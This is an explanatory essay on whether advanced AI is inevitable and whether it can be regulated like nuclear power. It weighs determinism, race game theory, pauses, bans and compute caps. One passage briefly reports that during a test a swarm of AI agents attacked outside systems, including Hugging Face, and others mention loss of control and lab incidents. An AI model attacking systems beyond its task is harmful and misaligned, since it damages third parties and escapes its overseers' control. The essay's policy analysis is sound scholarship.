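# Is advanced AI inevitable, and can it be regulated like nuclear power?

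## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI that equals or outdoes people at nearly all such work. Whether anyone could stop them, and whether governments should try, has been in dispute for years. One common position holds that such systems are coming in any case, and that governments should handle them as they handled nuclear power. In steps, the argument runs:

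1. Whatever people can engineer, they will engineer.
2. People can engineer advanced AI.
3. So people will build advanced AI.
4. Advanced AI carries grave risks.
5. The realistic response is to recognise those risks and regulate the technology.
6. Nuclear power shows that this works.

Step 3 is the inevitability claim, that advanced AI will arrive whatever any person, company or state decides. It follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 does not follow from steps 3 and 4 alone. It also requires that nobody can prevent the technology or delay it for long, since otherwise leaving it unbuilt would be a realistic response too. Step 6 offers nuclear power as a precedent, and a person could accept all the earlier steps but think it is the wrong one. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to that position. Amodei names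 four risks that call for binding rules: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wants compulsory outside testing of large models and a government power to block their release. But he bases his current proposal on aircraft regulation and reserves the comparison with nuclear material for more powerful systems that may come later.

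### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call AI inevitable may mean that someone will build it eventually. They may mean that it will come soon whatever anyone does, even if governments act together. Or they may mean that no single actor's restraint would change the outcome, because a rival would carry on. The second claim is the strongest, because the other two must be true if it is, but both could be true without it.

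The atomic bomb shows how they can differ. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs and pointed to German interest in the metal. The historian G. Pascal Zachary tells the story in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). The letter helped bring about the Manhattan Project, which had enormous resources and aimed to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany, it turned out, never made a sustained effort to build one.

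In 1939, it was a good bet that someone would eventually build an atomic bomb. Physicists in several countries knew the science, and by 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs of their own. But it was false that the bomb would come soon whatever anyone did. It existed in 1945 because one government paid for it, and without that decision the war would almost certainly have ended before anyone had one. It was also false that no single actor's restraint would have mattered, because there was only one serious contender. AI has several, so we can't settle the question for AI from this example. The example does show that a technology can be certain to arrive eventually while its date depends on a decision.

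People who say that no single actor's restraint matters usually point to competition. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that two arms races are under way, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks Washington has left the companies alone largely because of the rivalry with China, and that controlling them therefore requires an agreement between the two states. On this account, the two countries might be able to stop, but only together.

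All three meanings appear in one paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. He writes that powerful AI was probably "inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", which is a claim about the long run. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He also argues that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would continue. But he makes an exception for denying those states chips and chip-making machines, which could slow them down for a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. That delay is modest, but governments would choose it, so the pace is partly up to them.

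*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can still restrain AI development but may lose the ability to do so, even if they come to agree that restraint is necessary. Chips are spreading to smaller countries, researchers keep publishing ways to train models on scattered machines, and companies are racing to automate AI research. If the paper is right, the claim that advanced AI will arrive soon whatever anyone does is false today but could become true if governments don't act.

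Political debate tends to blur these distinctions. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often treated the development of AI as unavoidable, and senators adopted this assumption. William Dally of the chip designer NVIDIA told them that the "genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. His point is fair for algorithms that already exist, but much weaker for systems not yet built, which will need large numbers of scarce chips. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. He was predicting a political outcome that he was in a position to influence.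 Leach, a sharp critic of the industry, concludes that the belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to set aside laws that might have slowed development.

A related philosophical view, technological determinism, holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits this view with directing attention to the hard physical limits on future systems, but faults it for understating how institutions and interests shape a technology's path. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a strong and a weak version among forecasters who expect AI to transform society. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave the strong version in 1993, arguing that accelerating progress, an "intelligence explosion" and the human desire for competitive advantage were enough to make a machine-driven transformation of humanity certain.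 The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the weak version, which depends on technological development continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions likely but neither guaranteed. Human decisions affect whether development continues, so the weak version, unlike Vinge's, leaves room for restraint.

Fisher and Severini also point out that the belief that AI will transform the world helps to make itself true, because companies that hold it have a strong reason to hurry to build the technology first. Einstein's letter had a similar effect, since it helped to start a race for the atomic bomb against Germany, which was hardly trying to build one.

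### What "advanced AI" means, and what AI can do now

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Its developers train it by running it on huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so it can be well behind newer models a year later.

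Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Kenneth Payne writes in The Spectator that AI has long been superhuman at narrow jobs such as predicting how proteins fold, but that real superintelligence would have to surpass people in all areas. "Advanced AI" in the argument covers the range from systems somewhat beyond today's frontier models up to superintelligence, and people who use the phrase do not always say which part of that range they mean.

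Proposals for regulation often use training compute because a developer can calculate it in advance. *The Closing Window* notes that no one currently knows what a system will be able to do before training it. Compute and capability are related, though. Amodei cites more than a decade of evidence for "scaling laws", by which general ability rises with computing power, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* relays the finding that computing power has grown exponentially since 2012. Payne doubts that a threshold based on either would work well, because a regulator can hardly specify the dangerous abilities it is looking for and computing power is "little better" as a measure.

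In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was among the biggest open problems in mathematics (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof fills about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). As of December 2026, AI is weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own daily work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

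The evaluation nonprofit METR has found the same unevenness in AI research, where progress could speed up further progress. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a substantial step above the company's Fable 5.1 model on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Step 2 is therefore already true of machines that outdo experts at some of the hardest checkable work. It is still a forecast for superintelligence,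 though a far less speculative one than it was a few years ago.

### Reactors, bombs and the fuel they share

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons both depend on fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, with each fission causing one more on average, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. In a bomb, each fission causes more than one other on average, so the reaction grows until it blows the material apart, in about a millionth of a second.

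Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need. The two forms are almost identical chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. The same kind of centrifuge can also enrich uranium to the level of about 90 per cent that bomb-makers want.

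Enriching reactor fuel into bomb material also takes less work than one might expect from the percentages. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235. To raise that share to 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving 175. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but on typical assumptions a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done about two-thirds of the work of making weapons material.

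Plutonium is another route to a bomb. Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which also undergoes fission. Reprocessing, the chemical treatment of spent fuel, extracts the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or a bomb. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe reprocessing for plutonium and enrichment to bomb grade as steps with no peaceful purpose. That is too strong for reprocessing, since France runs power reactors partly on recovered plutonium. But they are right that a country can run reactors without doing either step at home, because it can buy low-enriched fuel. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) notes that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of the materials involved.

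Governments therefore built two separate systems of control. National regulators license reactors and try to prevent accidents. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, a 2023 Time article by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, describes how a licence requires an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Step 6 concerns reactors, but its defenders often cite the record of both systems. Verdict's *Faculty CEO makes a business case for nuance in regulating AI*, for instance, credits strict rules and inspection by bodies like the IAEA with reasonable success in preventing both nuclear disasters and the development of nuclear weapons. One system could easily have worked better than the other, so evidence that inspectors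 slowed the spread of bombs would not show that licensing made reactors safe at a bearable cost.

### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

Fission is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both peaceful uses and harmful or military ones. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is one that people use across most of the economy. The Spectator Australia compares the two. In 1946 the United States put all civil and military uses of atomic energy under one Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions it divided between two agencies in 1974. A similar "Department of Electricity" is hypothetical. A single agency could supervise a few reactors and weapons plants, but electricity is used in every workshop and home.

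AI belongs to both categories. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) classes it with the steam engine, electricity and the printing press, as a technology that can spread to virtually every sector. It is also dual-use, and nothing like the gap between 4 and 90 per cent uranium enrichment separates its peaceful uses from its harmful ones. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists design medicines and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A law covering all AI would affect almost every business, which is one reason proposals such as Amodei's apply only to models above a threshold of training compute.

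The view that AI is coming and governments must regulate it has two rivals with serious support. One is that governments can slow or stop AI, and the other is that strict regulation would fail or do harm. These are the usual positions, though individual defenders sometimes depart from them.

| Step | Build and regulate | Slow or stop | Avoid strict regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whatever people can engineer, they will | Accepts | Rejects | Usually accepts |
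| 2. People can engineer advanced AI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, though some doubt superintelligence |
| 3. So people will build it | Accepts | May grant "eventually"; rejects "soon whatever anyone does" | Accepts |
| 4. It carries grave risks | Accepts | Accepts, and often rates them higher | Disputes their size or likelihood |
| 5. The realistic response is to regulate | Accepts | Rejects, as too little | Rejects strict rules |
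| 6. Nuclear power shows that this works | Accepts | Looks to limits on weapons instead | Rejects, citing the cost to nuclear power |

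## The case that AI will be built anyway and must be regulated

Anyone who accepts all six steps of the argument has to explain why people will not leave advanced AI unbuilt, and how governments could control a technology they cannot prevent. Social critics were discussing the first question decades before today's AI companies existed, though they meant their explanations as complaints.

### "If it can be done, it must be done"

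In the mid-1960s the Canadian philosopher George Grant objected to the money and talent that the United States and the Soviet Union were pouring into space travel. He thought the reasoning behind it was that if something was possible, "it must be done and it surely will be done". He called this "the autonomy of technique" and complained that nobody asked any longer whether technique served human good. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan called the same attitude the "technological imperative", which he described in 1974 as the assumption that people have to introduce every new means, regardless of its purpose or consequences. McLuhan's New Sciences' *If it can be done, it must be done* quotes both men but leaves open which of them used the phrase first, or whether both took it from someone else.

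In *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*, an essay of the late 1960s, the systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan complained that planners now treated feasibility as a reason to act. The title reverses the usual philosophical principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The physicist Dennis Gabor is often credited with a "law" that whatever can be made will be made, but writers word it differently, so it is safer to paraphrase than to quote.

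These critics were describing an attitude, and people can change their attitudes. McLuhan himself wrote in 1964 that we can, if we choose, "think things out before we put them out". Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave a less psychological account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Once people depend on a technology, they have to supply whatever keeps it working. Cars need paved roads, fuel stations, traffic police and insurers, and few of the people who provided these chose a society built around the car. Winner called this drift. It can happen without anyone believing in an imperative, but political action can still influence it, because drift depends partly on nobody considering the overall result.

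Step 1 of the AI argument is a forecast. It gets only weak support from an attitude that people could give up or from drift that they could notice and correct.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

A more careful forecast is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Sandberg examines this wording and its implications in *Differential Technology Development*.

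The condition concerns technological development as a whole, so a ten-year pause in AI alone would not violate it. Someone who accepts the conjecture should therefore expect AI to arrive after the pause. The conclusion covers only important basic capabilities. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Looser versions drop the restriction to important basic capabilities. *Technological completion conjecture*, an online encyclopedia entry, extends the conclusion to every capability that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's forecast is also about capabilities, such as flying or curing a disease, and several different machines might provide the same capability.

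These arguments do not show when advanced AI will be built. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough, so people may have been able to build the machine for well over a century without doing so.

The main reason to believe the conjecture is that technical ability tends to become cheaper and more widespread, and only one capable person or group has to want the result. Suppose twenty groups could build something, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of deciding to do so in a given year. The chance that all twenty hold back that year is about 36 per cent (0.95^20), so someone will probably go ahead. With three groups, the chance that all hold back is 86 per cent over one year and 21 per cent over ten. Frontier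 AI is closer to the three-group case for now, because so few companies can afford to build it. The conjecture is therefore a good reason to expect that someone will build advanced AI eventually, but a weak reason to expect it soon.

### Competition as the mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a reason to expect powerful technologies sooner, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Some societies adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger in war. They then expand, defeat their neighbours or attract imitators, while societies that abstained lose ground or change their minds. Eventually the technologies that give an advantage are nearly everywhere, whether or not anyone thought they were good. Japan's rulers, for example, had tightly restricted foreign contact for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades the country had railways,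 a conscript army and a modern navy.

Dafoe argues that competition can make an outcome look inevitable over centuries and among many states, but that the decisions of particular people matter much more over a few years and among a few organisations. The argument that AI will be built anyway applies to a handful of companies over perhaps a decade, and it isn't obvious that competition determines outcomes as reliably at that scale.

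Still, in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone together. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) argues that states face similar pressure because they fear dependency and military surprise, and that Washington would probably not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was honouring it.

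### The race as a game

A simple game shows what this pressure can and cannot explain. Two sides, companies or states, each choose to race or to restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3, because both benefit from AI that someone took the time to make safe. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, they cut corners and get 1 each. The numbers are invented. The table shows one side's payoff for each combination of choices.

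| The other side | Restrain | Race | Race, with a penalty of 2 | Race, if racing alone is worth only 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Races | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Without a penalty, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore race and get 1, although both could have had 3 if they had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint does not solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

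Now suppose an authority takes 2 from anyone who races. Racing then brings 2 instead of 4 if the other side restrains itself, and −1 instead of 1 if the other side races, so restraint is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. If the authority catches only some racers, a penalty of 2 works only if it catches more than half of them. That is why it matters so much whether Washington and Beijing could check on each other.

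Two sides that meet repeatedly can sometimes show restraint without an authority to enforce it. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A side that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so restraint can hold if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But a company or state that expects the winner to gain a permanent lead doesn't expect another round.

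The result also depends on racing alone being worth 4. That payoff should be lower if the lone racer might lose control of what it builds, since it would then be in danger along with everyone else. If the payoff is 2, a side that expects the other to restrain does better by restraining too, getting 3 instead of 2. Mutual restraint is then stable without any penalty. Mutual racing is also stable, because a side that expects the other to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains, restraint brings 3*p* on average and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. In this version, inspections can help even if nobody can punish a cheat, because they give each side reason to trust the other.

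It is hard to tell which version of the game AI developers are playing. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, publicly agreed with Dario Amodei that AI development should slow down. Their agreement doesn't show which one they are playing, because in both versions each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. The versions differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that the others had stopped. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) comes closest to answering this. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

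Steps 4 and 5 of the argument are therefore connected. The more serious the risks that developers and governments recognise, the less they gain by racing alone, and the weaker the claim that nobody can stop. Someone who thinks the risks are catastrophic needs another reason to think restraint is hopeless, which could be distrust or a belief that rivals underestimate the danger.

### From inevitability to regulation

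Altman stated the inevitability claim bluntly over dinner with a reporter in 2019. "Technology happens because it is possible," he said, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb (NZ Herald profile). Taken literally, the remark is false, since Babbage's machine was possible but he never completed it. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects in Obsolete (2025) that the remark presents invention as a fact of nature, when it results from human choices.

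In 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a worldwide surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, to inspect the most powerful projects. Hassabis has also called for a body like the IAEA, along with a shared research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

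The strongest current version of the view relies much less on the claim that AI is inevitable. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) repeated his warning about authoritarian states and added that leaving AI unbuilt would deprive people of its benefits, while building it too fast would be reckless. His November essay still opposes a pause, but it rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether its developers lose control of it depends on how they train and inspect it. If that is right, regulation can do the most good by governing how AI is built. Inevitability is then almost a side issue, because someone could think a pause feasible and still prefer careful building for the sake of the medicines AI could help produce.

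Amodei does want to slow down. He thinks that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he saw little point in a slowdown, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

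Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that the man asking to pace the race runs Anthropic, the company now winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the industry write its own rules, but it does not affect whether the rest of the world could stop developing AI.

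Anna August audits AI systems and does not sell a frontier model. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, reasons that any company or country would lose too much by stopping first, so a pause is unlikely. She asks instead for independent oversight through registration, incident reporting and audits, none of which would require anyone to slow down. Her premise is plausible, but it is not enough to support her conclusion, because companies and countries that won't stop first might still stop together, as the game with an enforced penalty shows. She would also have to argue that such an agreement is unlikely, which is a judgement about politics. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes the opposite judgement, or at least wants to test it. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that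 it was serious, try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if that failed.

Defenders of step 6 argue that nuclear history shows a country can compete and regulate at once. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let American companies into the nuclear business under a single federal regulator while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union. The article credits the law with decades of safe commercial leadership and calls for similarly central rules for AI. Critics of nuclear regulation would dispute the claim about commercial leadership. Even so, the example shows that a government in an arms race can license a civilian industry, though not that it can restrain the race itself.

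### Governing what nobody can stop

Calling a technology unstoppable and then asking governments to regulate it seems contradictory, because competition strong enough to defeat a ban could also defeat the rules.

One reply is that even if a capability is bound to arrive eventually, rules can affect the order in which technologies arrive, how fast they come, what form they take and how people use them. Sandberg focuses on order and describes a strategy called differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risks relative to those that create them. He sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, he argues, the Americas would have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought. Both technologies would still have arrived. The equivalent for AI would be to have good methods of inspecting and controlling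 models before the models that most need them.

Rules about use can work even when some people evade them. A 2006 US law barred banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, without banning the gambling itself. Determined gamblers could get around it, but Sandberg writes that it held back the growth of an American market. The US government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s was much less successful, because code crosses borders so easily. Gambling sites needed banks, which the government could regulate, whereas encryption users didn't depend on any such intermediary. Frontier AI developers need chips, data centres, investors and paying customers, so for now they are more like the gambling sites. Karpf, who rejects the claim that AI is inevitable, relies on the same mechanism when he says that regulation rewards some uses of a technology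 and punishes others.

This reply works best for rules that place a light burden on companies. A company will accept an audit that delays it by a few days, because breaking the law would gain it little. But if a rule would make it lose the lead, competition pushes against that rule almost as hard as against a pause. August's requirements are light, while the burden of the speed limits that Amodei proposes would depend on how strict they are. Under the very mild version that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted as an experiment, the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this delay so small as to be nearly worthless. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models would follow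 once AI began to improve itself in earnest, the delays would total 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

A government that could delay determined developers by a year or two, at home and abroad, would have most of what it would need to impose a pause. People who think governments can regulate AI strictly but cannot pause it are therefore left with a narrow argument, such as that voters and companies would accept a slowdown but not a halt because a slowdown still delivers the benefits. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what people will agree to, and technological determinism doesn't support it.

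### "Somebody else would have"

Individuals also use the inevitability claim to judge their own part in the work. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (Silk, 2023) adds that Hinton thought a halt impractical, given the competition between companies and between nations, and wanted development to continue because AI could do "wonderful things".

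The strength of the excuse depends first on how soon somebody else would have done the same work. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on graphics chips. A group in Switzerland had won smaller contests with similar methods the year before, so for that result, at least, somebody else would have got there soon. Hinton would have been harder to replace in the 1980s and 1990s, when most AI researchers had little faith in neural networks. Without him the field might have progressed years more slowly, and Amodei thinks even a year or two can matter a great deal.

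Whether "someone else would build it anyway" is a good excuse also depends on how careful the other person would have been. *Obsolete* describes the version that circulates inside AI companies: if they don't build human-level AI, someone less responsible will. This turns the excuse into a reason to build. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined the same reasoning in 1973 through the story of George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Judged only by the consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this left out the important fact that George himself would be making the weapons.

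Even judged by its consequences, a careful company's entry can make matters worse by speeding up its rivals. Suppose a careless company would finish in three years with a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one could finish in two years with a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk falls to 10 per cent. But if its entry makes the careless company hurry, so that both finish in two years and the careless one's risk rises to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 28 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He argues that Anthropic makes up for it by getting competitors to copy its safety practices, and says he has seen this happen when job candidates tell other companies which practice made them choose Anthropic.

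Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, but he quit the industry in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is". That gives a careful company in the lead a reason to continue, but it would not excuse the least careful company in the race, because any company that took its place would be at least as careful.

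## The case that AI development can be slowed or stopped

Supporters of restraint argue that people can prevent advanced AI from arriving soon, though many would grant that someone will probably build it eventually. They also argue that calling it inevitable helps to bring it about.

### A belief that can make itself true

Companies that think advanced AI is coming hurry to build it first, as Fisher and Severini observed. People outside the industry who expect it too have little reason to organise against it. In 2022 Katja Grace noticed a similar resignation among people who worked on the risks of AI. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she joked that they were arrogant enough to imagine building a god-like machine, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, but she objected that people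 dismissed the idea before thinking about it.

Garrison Lovely's 2025 essay in Obsolete describes an extreme form of the belief that human-level AI is inevitable. It is held by effective accelerationists, members of a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. They trace this inevitability to the second law of thermodynamics, and their manifesto describes an engine of "technocapital" that "cannot be stopped". Under the second law, the total disorder of an isolated system does not decrease, but this doesn't determine what machines people build. Lovely accepts that powerful forces drive AI development but argues that people have shaped such forces before.

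Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs an ethics centre at UMass Boston, points out in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024) that AI companies make money when people adopt AI, so they have an obvious interest in people believing that it is unavoidable. He also thinks that talk of inevitability leads governments to favour an arms race over arms control. Some of his evidence is now out of date, such as a 2024 report that AI had had almost no economic impact. His main historical example is the smartphone, which seemed unavoidable until evidence of harm to teenagers led American school districts to ban phones. The bans show that people can reverse how they use a technology, but they are weaker evidence that people could have prevented it, since nearly everyone still has a phone.

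If racing alone is dangerous enough that each side in the AI race would match the other's restraint, their beliefs about each other can decide the outcome. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Such beliefs make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) suggests that AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which case "obviously our opponents will defect" can be a self-fulfilling prediction. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

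He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if the first country builds it, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. In the last case, the resulting world is somewhere between the ones each country would want. The outcomes can be scored for the first country as 0 for extinction, 1 for a world it leads, *v* for a world its rival leads, and halfway between the last two for the shared world. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to the first country and restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, so restraint is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11. The first country should therefore match its rival's restraint unless it thinks a world led by the rival would be hardly better than extinction.

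Some politicians may think that, and others may not believe in the danger at all. Carlsmith admits that a country that dismisses the risk might rush to develop AI no matter what it expected its rivals to do. Reassuring it about its rivals wouldn't change its mind, because it would need evidence about AI itself.

### Slowing down, pausing and banning

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. They want superintelligence to take perhaps a decade to develop instead of one year, so that society has longer to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

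A conditional pause lets development continue until an agreed trigger, such as a model failing a safety test. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes this kind of pause for frontier developers and cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Developers would still have to agree on the tests and on who decides that a model has failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated recent incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported in September, but no shared rule required their competitors to pause too.

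A ban on superintelligence forbids one kind of system from the outset and can leave most of the industry alone. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a call for such a ban. The signers want it to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the public needed a much stronger say in such decisions.

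A ban that can end resembles a conditional pause, but the burden of proof is reversed. A conditional pause lets work go on until someone shows that a system is dangerous, while the proposed ban would stop anyone from starting until someone has shown that it is safe.

### Aguirre's four measures

The most detailed of the older plans comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that the world not build AI that is at once highly general, highly capable and autonomous. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", which people could use for particular jobs without handing over control. In *Chapter 8*, he separates what governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway advance to superintelligence, from powerful general systems, which they should manage. The prohibition has to be international, because developers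 could otherwise move to a country without one.

Keep The Future Human, the essay's website, lists four measures. The first is compute oversight, a standard way of tracking and verifying how much computing power developers use. The second is hard caps on that power, which governments would enforce through law and the chips themselves. According to Aguirre's appendix, an international agency and its member states would agree on the caps, which would be legally binding in those states. The agency could lower a cap to offset better algorithms, or raise it given something like a proof of safety.

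The third measure is stricter liability. Building or running a highly general, capable and autonomous system would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that American courts apply to blasting with explosives. The developer would have to pay for any harm, even if it had taken reasonable care. The fourth is a set of safety and security standards that become more demanding as a system's capability and risk increase.

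Of these, only the caps would directly stop anyone from building superintelligence. Liability could make companies and their insurers more careful about accidents they expect to survive, but nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

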